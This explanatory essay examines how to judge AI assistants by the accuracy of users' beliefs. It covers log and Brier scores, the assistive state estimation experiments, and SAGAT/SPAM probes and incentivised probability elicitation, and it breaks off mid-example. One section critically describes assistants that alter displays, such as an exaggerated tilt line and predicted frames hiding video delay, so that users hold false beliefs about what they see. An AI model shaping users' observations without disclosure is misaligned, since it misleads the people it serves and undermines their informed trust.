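# Judging AI assistance by the accuracy of human beliefs as well as by task performance

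## What it means to score a belief

AI assistants help people find their way, steer remote vehicles, check facts and decide when to plant crops. The usual way to judge such an assistant is by task performance, which is how well people do the job with its help, measured in points earned, time taken or share of correct decisions. Another way is to measure how accurate people's beliefs are after the assistant has helped them. This is harder because beliefs, unlike performance, can't be observed directly.

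Suppose a person with poor sight visits an office building for the first time. A phone speaks directions: forward ten metres, left, forward four, stop. The visitor follows them and reaches the right door. The visitor may now know where in the building that door is, or how to get back to the lift, but reaching the door isn't evidence either way, because someone who only followed the directions would have reached it too.

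Most navigation aids for blind and partially sighted people give turn-by-turn guidance. Jain, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *I Want to Figure Things Out*, grant that this guidance gets people to their destinations, but cite several researchers who object that it makes them passive. The objection rests on a distinction between route knowledge (a path and the landmarks along it) and survey knowledge (the layout of the place, as on a map). Route knowledge is enough to follow the usual path, but it may not be enough to find another way if a corridor is closed.

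Clemenson, Maselli and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking GPS navigation* (2021) with 53 sighted people at Microsoft's campus. Participants had to find five places. Some followed turn-by-turn directions read aloud by an experimenter, while the others chose their own way towards a continuous sound that seemed to come from the destination. Both groups walked about 2.3 kilometres. Afterwards, participants pointed towards the five places from a new spot and marked them on a bare map. Among the 24 newcomers to the campus, those who had followed directions pointed 51 degrees off on average, compared with 34 degrees for those who had followed the sound. Their map marks were 178 metres off, compared with 86 metres. Among employees who already knew the campus, the differences were small. The groups were also small, and by the researchers' own calculation the study needed 80 participants. Pointing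 is also a coarse measure, because it gives a single direction and doesn't show how sure the person was.

### From observation to result

The *state* is the set of facts about the world that matter to the task: here, where the visitor stands and which way they face. The visitor has no direct access to it and has to rely on *observations*, such as a spoken sentence or the echo of a lobby. A *belief* is the set of probabilities the visitor gives to the possible states, and a *belief update* is the process by which an observation changes those probabilities. The visitor's *policy* is the rule that turns beliefs into actions. Actions then have results, which depend on the true state as well, and task performance measures the results. In short:

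state → observation → belief → action → result

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, work with this chain in designing assistive state estimation, a method that changes what users observe in order to correct what they believe. One of their examples is a phone that names a nearby object instead of giving an order. Suppose our visitor has come in by either the north or the south entrance and thinks the two equally likely. The phone mentions a revolving door. If it would do so 60% of the time at the north entrance and 15% of the time at the south one, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

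$$b(\text{north}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.15} = 0.8$$

If the phone had mentioned a wall, which is equally likely at either entrance, the belief would have stayed at 50%. Mentioning a landmark that exists only at the north entrance would have identified the entrance with certainty. Real people may update differently, for example if they miss the announcement or don't know which entrance has the revolving door.

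"Turn left" is also an observation in the chain, but a visitor whose policy is to obey will take the right action whatever they believe about the building. A good result is therefore weak evidence about the visitor's belief. A bad result is ambiguous too, since the visitor may have had the wrong belief, or the right belief and a poor policy.

### Putting a number on it

Write $b(s)$ for the probability a person gives to state $s$, and $s^*$ for the true state. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability the person placed on the truth:

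$$\text{log score} = \ln b(s^*)$$

It is 0 for someone who was certain of the truth, and it falls without limit as the probability on the truth approaches zero. The *Brier score*, for a proposition that is either true or false, is the squared gap between the probability $p$ that the person gave it and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

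Here a Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. With more than two states, one adds up the squared gaps for all of them. Lower is better for the Brier score, while higher is better for the log score as written here. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front of the logarithm and note that both conventions are in use, so readers who go to the literature will need to check the sign first.

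Now let two visitors, Rosa and Tom, hear the phone mention the revolving door. Someone asks them which entrance they are at, and both answer "north". Rosa is 97% sure and Tom 55%. A test that counts correct answers gives them the same mark. The belief scores do not:

| Belief in "north" | Log score if north | Log score if south | Average log score | Brier score if north | Brier score if south | Average Brier score |
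|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, 97% | −0.03 | −3.51 | −0.73 | 0.001 | 0.941 | 0.189 |
| Tom, 55% | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.64 | 0.203 | 0.303 | 0.223 |
| Bayes' rule, 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.160 |

The averages are for many such occasions, on which the entrance really is the north one 80% of the time. On any single occasion at the north entrance Rosa comes out best, although what she heard did not justify 97%. It takes many occasions for that kind of luck to wash out. Over the long run the 80% belief has the best average on both scores, and this is true by design. Both are *strictly proper*, which means that a person's expected score is best when they state exactly the probability they hold, and worse for any other statement. (Researchers who pay people for accurate reports rely on this.)

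Tom, however, does better than Rosa on the log score and worse on the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so evaluators have to pick a score that suits the use.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares a belief with another set of probabilities, $q$, instead of with one true state:

$$D(q \,\|\, b) = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{b(s)}$$

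The divergence between a person's belief $b$ and a reference belief $q$ is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give it as the divergence associated with the log score. It is the average log score a person loses by believing $b$ when $q$ is right. In the table, with the 80% belief as $q$, Tom loses 0.14 and Rosa 0.23. If $q$ puts all its probability on the true state, the divergence is the log score with its sign flipped. The measure is useful when nobody knows the state for certain and the best available estimate has to stand in for it. Reddy and colleagues use the assistant's own belief as $q$. A small divergence then shows that the user agrees with the assistant, but the assistant may be wrong.

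*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. About 80% of the claims to which a calibrated person gives an 80% probability turn out to be true. Calibration is only part of accuracy, because someone who always gives an event's long-run frequency as its probability is calibrated but still can't tell when the event is more or less likely to happen.

### Why score beliefs at all

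One reason is that the assistant may not know what the user is trying to do. Reddy and colleagues start from the point that an assistant that does not know the user's goal cannot work out the best action, but can still tell the user about the state and leave the action to them. In 2025 an Indian government programme sent 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, based partly on AI weather models. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the messages gave probabilities instead of advice for the same reason. A 30% chance that the first rains will not last may be too great a risk for a farmer whose livelihood depends on the crop, but acceptable to one with a secure income from elsewhere. The forecaster does not know which farmers are in which position. An evaluator does not know either,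 and so cannot count how many farmers made the correct decision.

A belief also has to serve for later decisions that nobody has thought of yet, and here the scores turn out to have a meaning that their formulas hide. Suppose a person must decide whether to act on some proposition. Acting when it is false costs $c$, and failing to act when it is true costs $1-c$. The sensible rule is to act when one's probability $p$ is at least $c$. Different tasks have different values of $c$. If the proposition is in fact true, the person goes wrong in exactly those tasks where $c$ is above $p$, and loses $1-c$ in each. Adding up the losses over all possible tasks, with two different weightings, gives:

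$$\int_p^1 2(1-c)\,dc = (1-p)^2 \qquad\qquad \int_p^1 \frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc = -\ln p$$

The first is the Brier score and the second is the log score with its sign flipped. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses this result, which goes back to the 1960s, to argue that machine-learning researchers should report such scores far more often. The Brier score weights all tasks equally, while the log score gives more weight to tasks in which one mistake is much worse than the other. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that this weight grows without bound as the gap between the two mistakes widens. This lowers Rosa's log score because her 97% does most damage in tasks where wrongly assuming "north" would be a disaster.

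So a belief score is a kind of performance score, averaged over many decisions the person might face, but this assumes that people act sensibly on what they believe.

The visitor at the door succeeded by following instructions, and something similar happens with chatbots. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, observe that a user may make the same final decision after reading an AI's answer, but with more or less confidence in it. Counting decisions misses this change, which may affect the user's next decision.

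### The view that only decisions matter

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens with a line from the meteorologist Allan Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Murphy went on to say that they gain value by influencing users' decisions. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) accordingly distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, from its value, meaning the benefit to the people who use it. Belief accuracy is quality in this sense. A visitor who will never enter the building again gains nothing from a mental map of it, and Clemenson and colleagues concede that drivers often care less about learning the area than about arriving on time.

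*Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) defines a score that finds the decision that would be best if a prediction were right, then records the profit that decision earns given what actually happened. Improving the probabilities doesn't raise the score unless it changes a decision.

Medical statisticians have made a related objection to the Brier score, which is that it averages over all possible tasks, including many with trade-offs that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues accept this and propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as thresholds between 5% and 20% for a biopsy. This seems right, but choosing the range requires knowing something about the user's decisions.

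Aitken and colleagues also partly favor using decisions as the measure. They would judge a forecast by whether farmers change what they do, not by the harvest. One season shows only one of many possible kinds of weather, and a cautious farmer may reasonably buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less on average. But their test works only if farmers understand the forecast correctly. Changed decisions cannot confirm this condition on beliefs, because a farmer who misread the forecast would also change plans.

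When someone faces one known decision with known stakes, the quality of that decision is a better measure than the accuracy of their beliefs. The case for scoring beliefs gets stronger as the tasks become more varied or harder to foresee.

### A truth to score against, and something to ask about

Both scores require a known truth. Wu and colleagues had 304 people set a slider between 0% and 100% before and after reading an AI's response. Some items were factual claims, such as where the 2016 Olympics took place, and the researchers could have scored every slider position on those. Others were matters of opinion, for which researchers can measure how far the AI moved people but not whether it moved them closer to the truth.

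A fair comparison also scores both sides on the same situations. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores from different sets of situations mix up the forecaster's skill with how predictable the situations were, and an assistant that people try only in simple buildings will look better than it is. The comparison should also account for what people would have believed without help. Aitken and colleagues describe a region where the rains have not come by June 26. Based on the historical record alone, the chance that they will arrive in the next week is 9%. A farmer who can see that it is still dry should already put the chance at about 42%, and a forecast deserves credit only for improving on that.

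Researchers must also choose which propositions to score. They can't ask about everything, and an assistant can leave our visitor quite certain where the entrance is but with no idea where the lift is. In *Navigating by Design*, Liu, Zhang and Sun (2025) had 75 students drive a route through a virtual city twice with spoken directions, on-screen directions or both, and then tested their memory of it without any guidance. Spoken directions led to better memory for the turns. The researchers found no significant difference between the kinds of guidance in how well students recognised scenes from the route, so a study that tested only scenes would have missed the effect. The facts that are easy to test may also not be the ones users want to know. The 12 visually impaired people whom Jain and colleagues interviewed needed to know the shapes of spaces and how objects were laid out in them, as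 well as the routes and points of interest that navigation aids already announce.

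## An assistant built to correct its user's beliefs

Reddy and colleagues designed assistive state estimation (ASE) for people who get information about the world but draw the wrong conclusions from it. A pilot may be unable to follow every instrument at once. Someone steering a space robot from the ground sees where the robot was a moment ago, and may react as if it were still there. Drivers overestimate the distance of cars in a side mirror. Although an assistant can't change how these people interpret what they see, it can change what they see so that their usual interpretation leads them to the right conclusions.

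ASE aims to give its users accurate beliefs. But when the researchers tested it on people, they reported only how well the people did and how well the people thought they did, so the results don't directly show whether their beliefs became more accurate.

### Choosing what to show

ASE repeats the same cycle many times during a task:

1. The assistant receives an observation and updates its own belief about the state.
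2. For each thing it could show the user, it predicts what the user would believe after seeing it.
3. It shows the option whose predicted belief is closest to its own belief.
4. The user acts, and the state changes.

When there are few possible states, the assistant updates its belief with a version of Bayes' rule that runs over time:

$$b(s_t) \propto p(o_t \mid s_t) \sum_{s_{t-1}} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, b(s_{t-1})$$

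The sum updates the old belief for the expected effect of the last action $a_{t-1}$. The factor in front adjusts the result for the new observation $o_t$. A visitor who thought they were beside the lift and then walked ten metres should now think they are ten metres past it, and can check this against the next thing they hear. In tasks with video, the formula is too slow to compute, so a neural network turns the history of images and actions into a single estimate of the state.

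The third step is the heart of the method:

$$\tilde{o}_t = \arg\min_{o \,\in\, \Omega} \; D\big(b_t \,\|\, \hat{b}_H(o)\big)$$

Here $\Omega$ contains everything the assistant could show, $b_t$ is the assistant's own belief, and $\hat{b}_H(o)$ is the belief it predicts the user would hold after seeing $o$, given everything the user has seen and done so far. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two beliefs are identical.

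Suppose our visitor is again unsure which entrance they are at, and the assistant is certain it is the north one. The divergence would be 0.69 if the assistant mentioned a wall, 0.22 if it mentioned the revolving door, and zero if it mentioned a sculpture that stands only at the north entrance, so ASE would mention the sculpture. But if the visitor doesn't know where the sculpture stands, hearing about it would leave their belief that they are at the north entrance at 50%, and the revolving door would be the better choice. The assistant therefore needs to know how this visitor would interpret each message.

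ASE's formula leaves out the user's goal, so it treats every part of the state as worth knowing. *MIRROR* (Chen, Fong and Soh, 2022) describes a more selective assistant, which simulates the result of each possible message and picks the messages that earn the most task reward, minus a penalty for communicating. When someone is driving in fog, for example, it highlights a car slowing down ahead and gives a spoken warning about one speeding up behind, but leaves out a third car whose position hardly affects what the driver should do. The driver may then be wrong about the third car, and would score lower on a measure of beliefs about all three cars, without driving any worse. However, the assistant needs a measure of good driving to choose its messages. Chen and colleagues tested it with 21 people in a driving simulator and found that they had fewer collisions, which is a measure of the task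 performance the method aims to improve.

### Working out what the user believed

To predict how a message will change a user's beliefs, ASE needs a model of how the user updates them. It learns this model from the user's past actions, assuming that people act sensibly given what they believe. If an action makes no sense in the true state, the assistant looks for a belief that would explain it and a belief update that would have produced that belief.

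*Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the ASE work, explains the idea with the example of a person flying a camera drone to find a herd of animals. The operator may misread the picture and so be wrong about where the drone is, or may know where it is but be wrong about how it responds to the joystick. ASE is designed to detect only the first kind of error.

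Let $\theta$ stand for one candidate belief update. The probability that a user of this kind takes action $a_t$ is

$$p(a_t \mid \theta) = \sum_s \pi(a_t \mid s)\, b_\theta(s)$$

where $b_\theta(s)$ is the probability that such a user would give to state $s$, and $\pi(a_t \mid s)$ is the probability that a near-optimal policy for the task would take that action in that state. (For states that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) The assistant then chooses the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable:

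$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid \theta)$$

The sum runs over every moment of every recorded attempt.

Suppose the lift is to the left from the north entrance and to the right from the south one. A visitor who wants the lift has just heard about the revolving door. If they use this information, they think there is an 80% chance that they are at the north entrance, and the formula predicts that they will turn left 80% of the time. If they ignore it, they will turn left 50% of the time. Suppose also that the assistant has records of ten such visits, with five turns to the left and five to the right. This result is about nine times as probable if the visitor ignores the revolving door, so the assistant concludes that they do and mentions something else next time.

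The formula describes someone who picks one possible state at random, in proportion to their belief, and then acts as if it were certain. Under this formula, a visitor who is 80% sure of being at the north entrance would turn left four times out of five, when they should turn left every time. Such a person also never has a reason to stop and find out more. But in one of the four experiments, people could stay where they were and wait for another message, which only makes sense for someone unsure of their position.

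Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, avoid this by making the policy depend on the whole belief, so that the modelled user can weigh the possibilities against each other. They apply the idea to a user whose memories of past observations decay, and who acts as well as possible on a belief rebuilt from those faulty memories. Their method could estimate how forgetful a user was from fewer than 100 steps in a maze. An assistant could then learn when a reminder was enough and when it had to recommend an action. All of the users were simulated, so it is unclear how well this works on people.

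ASE's way of learning depends on several assumptions. After each attempt it learns from, someone has to tell the assistant what the user was trying to do, and the assistant has to be able to compute a near-optimal policy for that task. It can then help with later tasks without knowing what they are. The user also has to follow something close to the near-optimal policy. If the visitor knows which entrance they are at but confuses left and right, the assistant will attribute the mistake to a false belief. Finally, at least one of the candidate belief updates has to resemble how the user actually thinks.

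Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's policy and belief update stay the same once the assistant starts to help. They say that performance tends to improve when people do adapt in practice. Even if it does, the assistant's model of their beliefs may no longer be right.

### Twelve people and four tasks

Twelve people, 11 men and one woman with an average age of 25, took part in all four experiments. The researchers assumed a user model in the first two experiments, and ASE learned it in the other two.

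| Task | What the assistant changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | Order in which rows of an image appeared | Share of correct guesses | 74.2% against 71.7%; F(1, 5452) = 7.97, p < .01 |
| Delayed driving | Predicted pictures in place of frozen ones | Game score | F(1, 11) = 41.01, p < .001 |
| Grid navigation | Which object a message mentioned | Time to reach the goal | F(1, 11) = 18.02, p < .01 |
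| Lunar lander | Angle of a tilt indicator | Average tilt | F(1, 11) = 6.30, p < .05 |

All four results favour ASE. The F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the unexplained variation in the data. A large value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

**Digit recognition.** Participants identified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. They saw one more row of pixels at each step and guessed the digit again. The rows appeared from top to bottom, in random order, or in the order ASE chose, which tended to start near the middle and with rows that contained a lot of ink.

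It isn't clear which of the other two orders the 71.7% belongs to. Reddy and colleagues write that their test compared ASE with the random order, but they describe 71.7% as the accuracy of the "unassisted" user, which is their name for the top-to-bottom order. The random order seems more likely, because they call ASE's lead over the top-to-bottom order substantial and the difference between 74.2% and 71.7% not substantial. The Reddy thesis, two years later, has the same wording.

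The p value for this task probably overstates the evidence. Each condition had 100 images with 28 guesses per image, so two conditions make 5,600 guesses. The 5,452 in the test is close to that, which suggests that the researchers counted each guess as a separate piece of evidence. But successive guesses about an image are not independent, because someone who thinks it is a 7 after 15 rows will usually still think so after 16.

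**Delayed driving.** Players steered a car that they saw from above. The picture alternated between running normally for a quarter of a second and freezing for a quarter of a second. Players could tell, but still steered as if the picture were current. The assistant received the same frozen pictures. It predicted the car's current position from the last fresh pictures and the player's recent steering, and displayed its prediction. Players gained points for reaching new stretches of road and lost points for leaving the road. This is the clearest result of the four, even though the assistant's predictions were imperfect. Reddy and colleagues point out that the predictions only had to be better than the player's own.

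**Grid navigation.** This task resembles our visitor's. Participants moved around a five-by-five grid without seeing where they were, and at each step a message named one object directly in front of them. They had an incomplete map. Of the 78 objects, 26 stood in only one place but were missing from the map, 26 were on the map but stood in several places, and 26 were on the map and stood in only one place. People could reliably work out where they were only from objects in this last group.

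A version of ASE that didn't learn about its users assumed that they knew every object, and often mentioned ones missing from the map. The full version learned that people ignored those objects, and mentioned only objects that were both unique and on the map. People then reached the goal faster than they did without help. The researchers had to pool data from several participants to learn this, because one person's actions were too noisy. Pooling worked because the researchers had created the same gap in everyone's knowledge. If people's misunderstandings differed, each person would need a separate model, which would require more data from that person.

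**Lunar lander.** Players fired a left or right thruster to keep a descending craft level. The researchers blended the craft into the background, so that players had to rely on a separate line that showed its tilt. They suspected that people underestimate small tilts and correct them too late. For each player, ASE fitted a curve that relates the angle on the screen to the angle the player believes:

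$$\text{believed angle} = -\pi + 2\pi\,\sigma(\theta_0 + \theta_1 \times \text{displayed angle})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. ASE then inverted the curve to find the display that would produce a true belief. If a player reads 20 degrees as 10, the line should show 20 degrees when the craft tilts by 10. The amount of exaggeration differed from player to player. The researchers used a simple rule as the near-optimal policy, firing one thruster or the other depending only on the direction of the tilt. The craft stayed more level with the exaggerated line, though a bigger signal might also help a player who saw the tilt correctly but reacted slowly.

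People also get better at games by playing them. To allow for this, Reddy and colleagues mixed the digit conditions at random and varied the order of the driving conditions between players. In the navigation and lander tasks, ASE had to come last because it learned from the earlier attempts, so they plotted performance from one attempt to the next instead. Performance stayed roughly flat before ASE began, then improved sharply. Gradual practice wouldn't normally produce that pattern, so the plot is a reasonable answer to the concern. A second group that continued without help would make it stronger, because people may also make a fresh effort when a new phase begins.

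### What the players believed

None of the results in the table is a belief score. The digit task comes closest because the person guesses the state itself, but the guess leaves out how sure they were.

Participants also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the navigation task, agreement that they could often work out their position and orientation rose from 5.50 without help to 6.83 with ASE. With the version that didn't learn about its users, it was 5.67, not significantly different from no help. Drivers' agreement that they could often tell the car's position from the picture rose from 3.50 to 4.75. Lander players' agreement that they could tell when the craft was tilted rose from 5.67 to 6.33, but whether they felt able to straighten it in time did not change significantly. These ratings concern people's beliefs about the state, but they measure how well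 people thought they knew it. Someone who was confident but wrong about their position on the grid would also have given a high rating.

The navigation program asked people for their beliefs. A screenshot in the conference version by Reddy and colleagues shows the question "What are your possible current positions and orientations?" above the prompt for the next move. The player has typed seven numbers, each standing for one position and direction. The researchers knew the player's true state, so they could have reported how often the list included it and how short the list was, but they did not. A list doesn't contain probabilities, but it would have been better evidence about beliefs than the ratings.

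Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether more accurate beliefs or some other feature of the help caused the improvements, "since we cannot directly measure those beliefs in real users". For example, a smooth picture may be easier to steer by than a jerky one, whatever the driver believes about the car's position. The researchers could read the beliefs of simulated users, and those beliefs did become more accurate, but the researchers had programmed how those users updated their beliefs.

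They reply that the ultimate goal is for people to make better decisions, and that matching beliefs achieved this in four different tasks. This is a fair reply if the only aim is to keep the lander level. But the argument for ASE was that accurate beliefs would help people with tasks the assistant has no information about. Participants never went on to a different kind of task in which a better grasp of the state would also have helped. If the drivers improved because the picture was smoother, there is little reason to expect the benefit to carry over to other tasks.

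Even in theory, better decisions don't guarantee better beliefs. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a person choosing between two settings for a computer command. One setting is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 point or 7. An assistant can show the person the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which only identifies the better setting. The person makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the manual, they average 3.86 points, because they often choose wrongly when only 1 point is at stake. With the summary, they always think the better setting is worth about 4 points, and they average 3.93.

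The summary thus leads to slightly better decisions but less accurate beliefs. Its reader can't tell whether the better setting is worth 1 or 7, so they get a log score of −0.69 on the full state, while the manual's reader gets a perfect 0. The gap in points is small and depends on what one assumes about how people make mistakes. Still, an assistant that maximised points would show the summary, while one that matched beliefs would show the manual.

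Reddy and colleagues suggest that future experiments should measure people's beliefs more directly while they make decisions. Finding the cause of the improvements would also require experiments that change people's beliefs without changing the rest of the assistance.

### A false tilt and a true belief

Suppose the lander display works as intended. The craft tilts by 10 degrees, the line shows 20, and the player believes the tilt is 10. The player would do very well on a belief score for the tilt. But if asked whether the line shows the craft's real angle, the player would presumably say yes, unless they knew about the exaggeration. The score misses this false belief because the state in this task is one number, the craft's angle.

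The false belief may not matter in one short game, but it could cause the player to misjudge the tilt later. With practice, players may learn to read the line correctly. They would then read a line at 20 degrees as 20 degrees and believe the craft is tilting twice as far as it is, whereas a display of the true tilt would have given them the right answer. ASE could detect the change in their actions and learn a new curve, but until then it would make their beliefs less accurate.

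The driving game raises a similar problem. Players' agreement that the picture was sometimes delayed fell from 6.83 to 4.25 when the assistant was drawing the missing frames. In a sense the players were right, because they were now looking at predictions instead of old frames, but the video feed was as delayed as before. This did little harm in the game. On a real road, a predicted picture can't show a pedestrian who stepped out after the last fresh frame, and a driver who thinks the picture is live has no reason to allow for one.

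Telling people what the assistant is doing might help. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows an assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes with what they see. They define interference as giving the person less information than an otherwise equivalent action would. By that definition, the lander display doesn't interfere as long as each true angle has its own displayed angle, because anyone who knew the rule could work out the true angle. The display is misleading because the player doesn't know the rule.

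Emmons and colleagues also say that a person "observes naively" if they take what they see at face value. For example, such a person reads 37 degrees on a thermometer and acts as if the temperature were 37, without wondering whether the assistant set the reading to tell them something. The lander display similarly relies on the player taking the line at face value. A player who learns that the line doubles the tilt may halve what they see. When the craft tilts by 10 degrees and the line shows 20, they will read the line as 10, as usual, then halve that and believe the tilt is 5. Telling the player about the doubling would then undo the correction, unless the assistant also switched to a model of an informed player.

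Car makers face the same choice with side mirrors, and they print a warning about the distortion on the glass. An assistant could also explain its exaggeration, but it would then have to relearn how the user reads the line. An evaluator can treat how the display works as part of the state, and ask players how far the craft is tilting and whether the line shows that angle.

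## Asking people what they believe

Researchers in two fields have developed better ways to ask people what they believe than the self-ratings in the ASE experiments. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, interrupt pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers to ask what is going on around them. Experimental economists ask people for a probability and pay them more the closer it is to the truth. Researchers can score both kinds of answer for accuracy, but asking either kind of question can change what people believe or do.

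### Questions in the middle of a task

Human-factors researchers measure what they call *situation awareness*. Most use Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The first two are beliefs about the current state, and the third is a belief about future states.

Endsley also introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The participant works in a simulator, such as a mock radar station. At a moment the participant can't predict, the researchers freeze the simulation, blank the displays and ask several questions, called probes, about the situation. The researchers mark the answers against those of experts who know everything that was happening, and the simulation resumes.

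*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews, which cover at least 477 studies, and collected the published advice on using SAGAT. Researchers should wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, leave three to six minutes between freezes, and vary the timing at random. A freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions. Participants should get three to five practice runs.

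The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the task keeps running, the displays stay on, and the researchers time the answer. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried both SPAM and SAGAT on 12 air traffic control instructors who were directing simulated flights. For SPAM, the instructor answered a call on a landline, and an experimenter read out a question and started a timer. One question was "Which has the lower altitude, TWA799 or AAL957?" and another was whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. For SAGAT, a laptop beeped, the simulation froze, and the instructor turned away from the radar screen to answer on the laptop. Each technique had only six questions with two possible answers each, so someone who guessed would have got three right on average.

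Durso and colleagues argue for leaving the displays on because awareness may sometimes consist of knowing where to look. A controller doesn't have to memorise an aircraft's call sign but must find it quickly when it is time to speak to the pilot. Controllers can do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about information that is normally in front of them.

The choice matters even more when the "display" is an AI assistant. Suppose researchers stop our visitor halfway down a corridor and ask which way the lift is. If they take the phone away first, the answer reflects what the visitor believes. If they don't, the visitor can ask the phone, and a quick, correct answer shows how well the visitor and the phone do together. That may be all that matters for someone who will always have the phone. But a study of how the assistant affected the person's own beliefs has to remove the assistant before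 asking.

### What else affects the answers

Answering a SAGAT question depends on memory. The controller may have known an aircraft's altitude when the screen went blank but forgotten it by the tenth question. However, Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, analysed 243 studies and concluded that SAGAT does not rely too heavily on memory. Moens and colleagues likewise report that earlier research found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory.

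SPAM removes most of the need for memory, but its answer times depend on how busy people are. A controller with a good grasp of the traffic may answer slowly because three pilots are calling at once. SPAM also lets people put off a question until they are ready, so the sample tends to miss the busiest moments, when their beliefs may be least accurate. People also differ in how they trade speed for accuracy, so two controllers with the same belief may have different answer times because one checks the screen before answering.

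Interruptions can also disturb the task. Moens and colleagues cite a review in which SPAM worsened performance or raised workload in 6 of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. SAGAT freezes the simulation, so the task makes no demands on participants while they answer, whereas SPAM's calls come while they are working. However, a study in the construction industry found SPAM less intrusive, and some participants in other studies complained about the freezes. Most real work also can't be frozen, since aircraft, for example, have to keep flying.

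Asking people questions may change their beliefs even if it doesn't change their performance. A participant who is asked about altitude learns that it matters, and may watch it more closely afterwards. The wording can also remind people of something they weren't using. Moens and colleagues say that more research is needed on whether SAGAT alters the awareness it measures. Drawing questions from a long and varied list makes it harder for participants to prepare, but experts have to write that list for each new task, and their judgement affects the result.

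### How often probes find a difference

Researchers usually know of some change that should affect situation awareness, such as a better display or more experience. A measurement technique's *sensitivity* is how often it detects the expected difference. Endsley put this at 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other questions asked during the task.

The 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended. They froze the simulation, analysed the answers by question or by level of awareness, and had enough participants. Moens and colleagues report 85.5% across all 152 studies in the count, which implies that about 80% of the other 88 found the expected difference. Some studies that departed from the method asked questions only at the end, froze the simulation only once or twice, or added all the answers into one score. A single score can hide a difference, because the total may not change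 if a new display makes people better at judging altitude but worse at judging speed.

SAGAT is ahead of SPAM even on the lower figure. But the two techniques were mostly used in different experiments, some of which may have had larger differences to find. Some of the missed differences may never have existed, because the researchers were wrong to expect them. Sensitivity also doesn't measure false alarms, so a technique that reported a difference every time would score 100%. Moens and colleagues add that all the evidence they found for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by Endsley, its inventor, although many other researchers carried out the underlying studies. They still recommend SAGAT as the best current method.

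Both techniques have a more basic limitation for scoring beliefs, because they usually record only whether an answer was right. Rosa, who was 97% sure of being at the north entrance, and Tom, who was 55% sure, would again get the same mark. A less common technique called QUASA also asks how confident people are in each answer. In one study using QUASA, higher ratings of one's own awareness went with higher confidence but lower accuracy.

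Most studies have found no significant correlation between such self-ratings and SAGAT or SPAM scores. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after doing well. This is another reason for caution about the ratings in the ASE experiments, because the players did better with assistance and may have concluded from their success that they had known where they were.

### Paying for an honest probability

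Asking for a probability would distinguish Rosa from Tom, but people may not bother to give an accurate one. In *Experimental methods*, a survey of ways to measure beliefs, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) note that people with nothing to gain may settle for a round number like 50%, or choose an answer that makes their earlier behaviour look sensible. Economists therefore often pay people according to a proper score, which rewards accuracy.

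Suppose a person believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $r$. Their expected Brier score is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and $(r-p)^2$ is zero when the report is honest and positive otherwise. So if the researcher pays \$8 minus \$8 times the Brier score, the person expects the most money when they report what they believe.

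The incentive is weak under this formula. A report that is off by 10 percentage points raises the expected Brier score by 0.01, which costs the person 8 cents on average.

This argument assumes that people are *risk-neutral*, meaning they care only about the average payment. Someone who is 80% sure and says so will get \$7.68 if the event happens and \$2.88 if it doesn't, an average of \$6.72. If they say 50% instead, they get \$6 either way. A person who dislikes risk may prefer to say 50%, or compromise on 70%.

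The *binarized scoring rule*, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, is meant to solve this problem. It uses the same numbers as chances of winning a fixed prize. Nobody can secure part of the prize by being cautious, so anyone who simply wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose the question is whether a red or a blue urn has been selected, and the participant is 80% sure that it is the red one:

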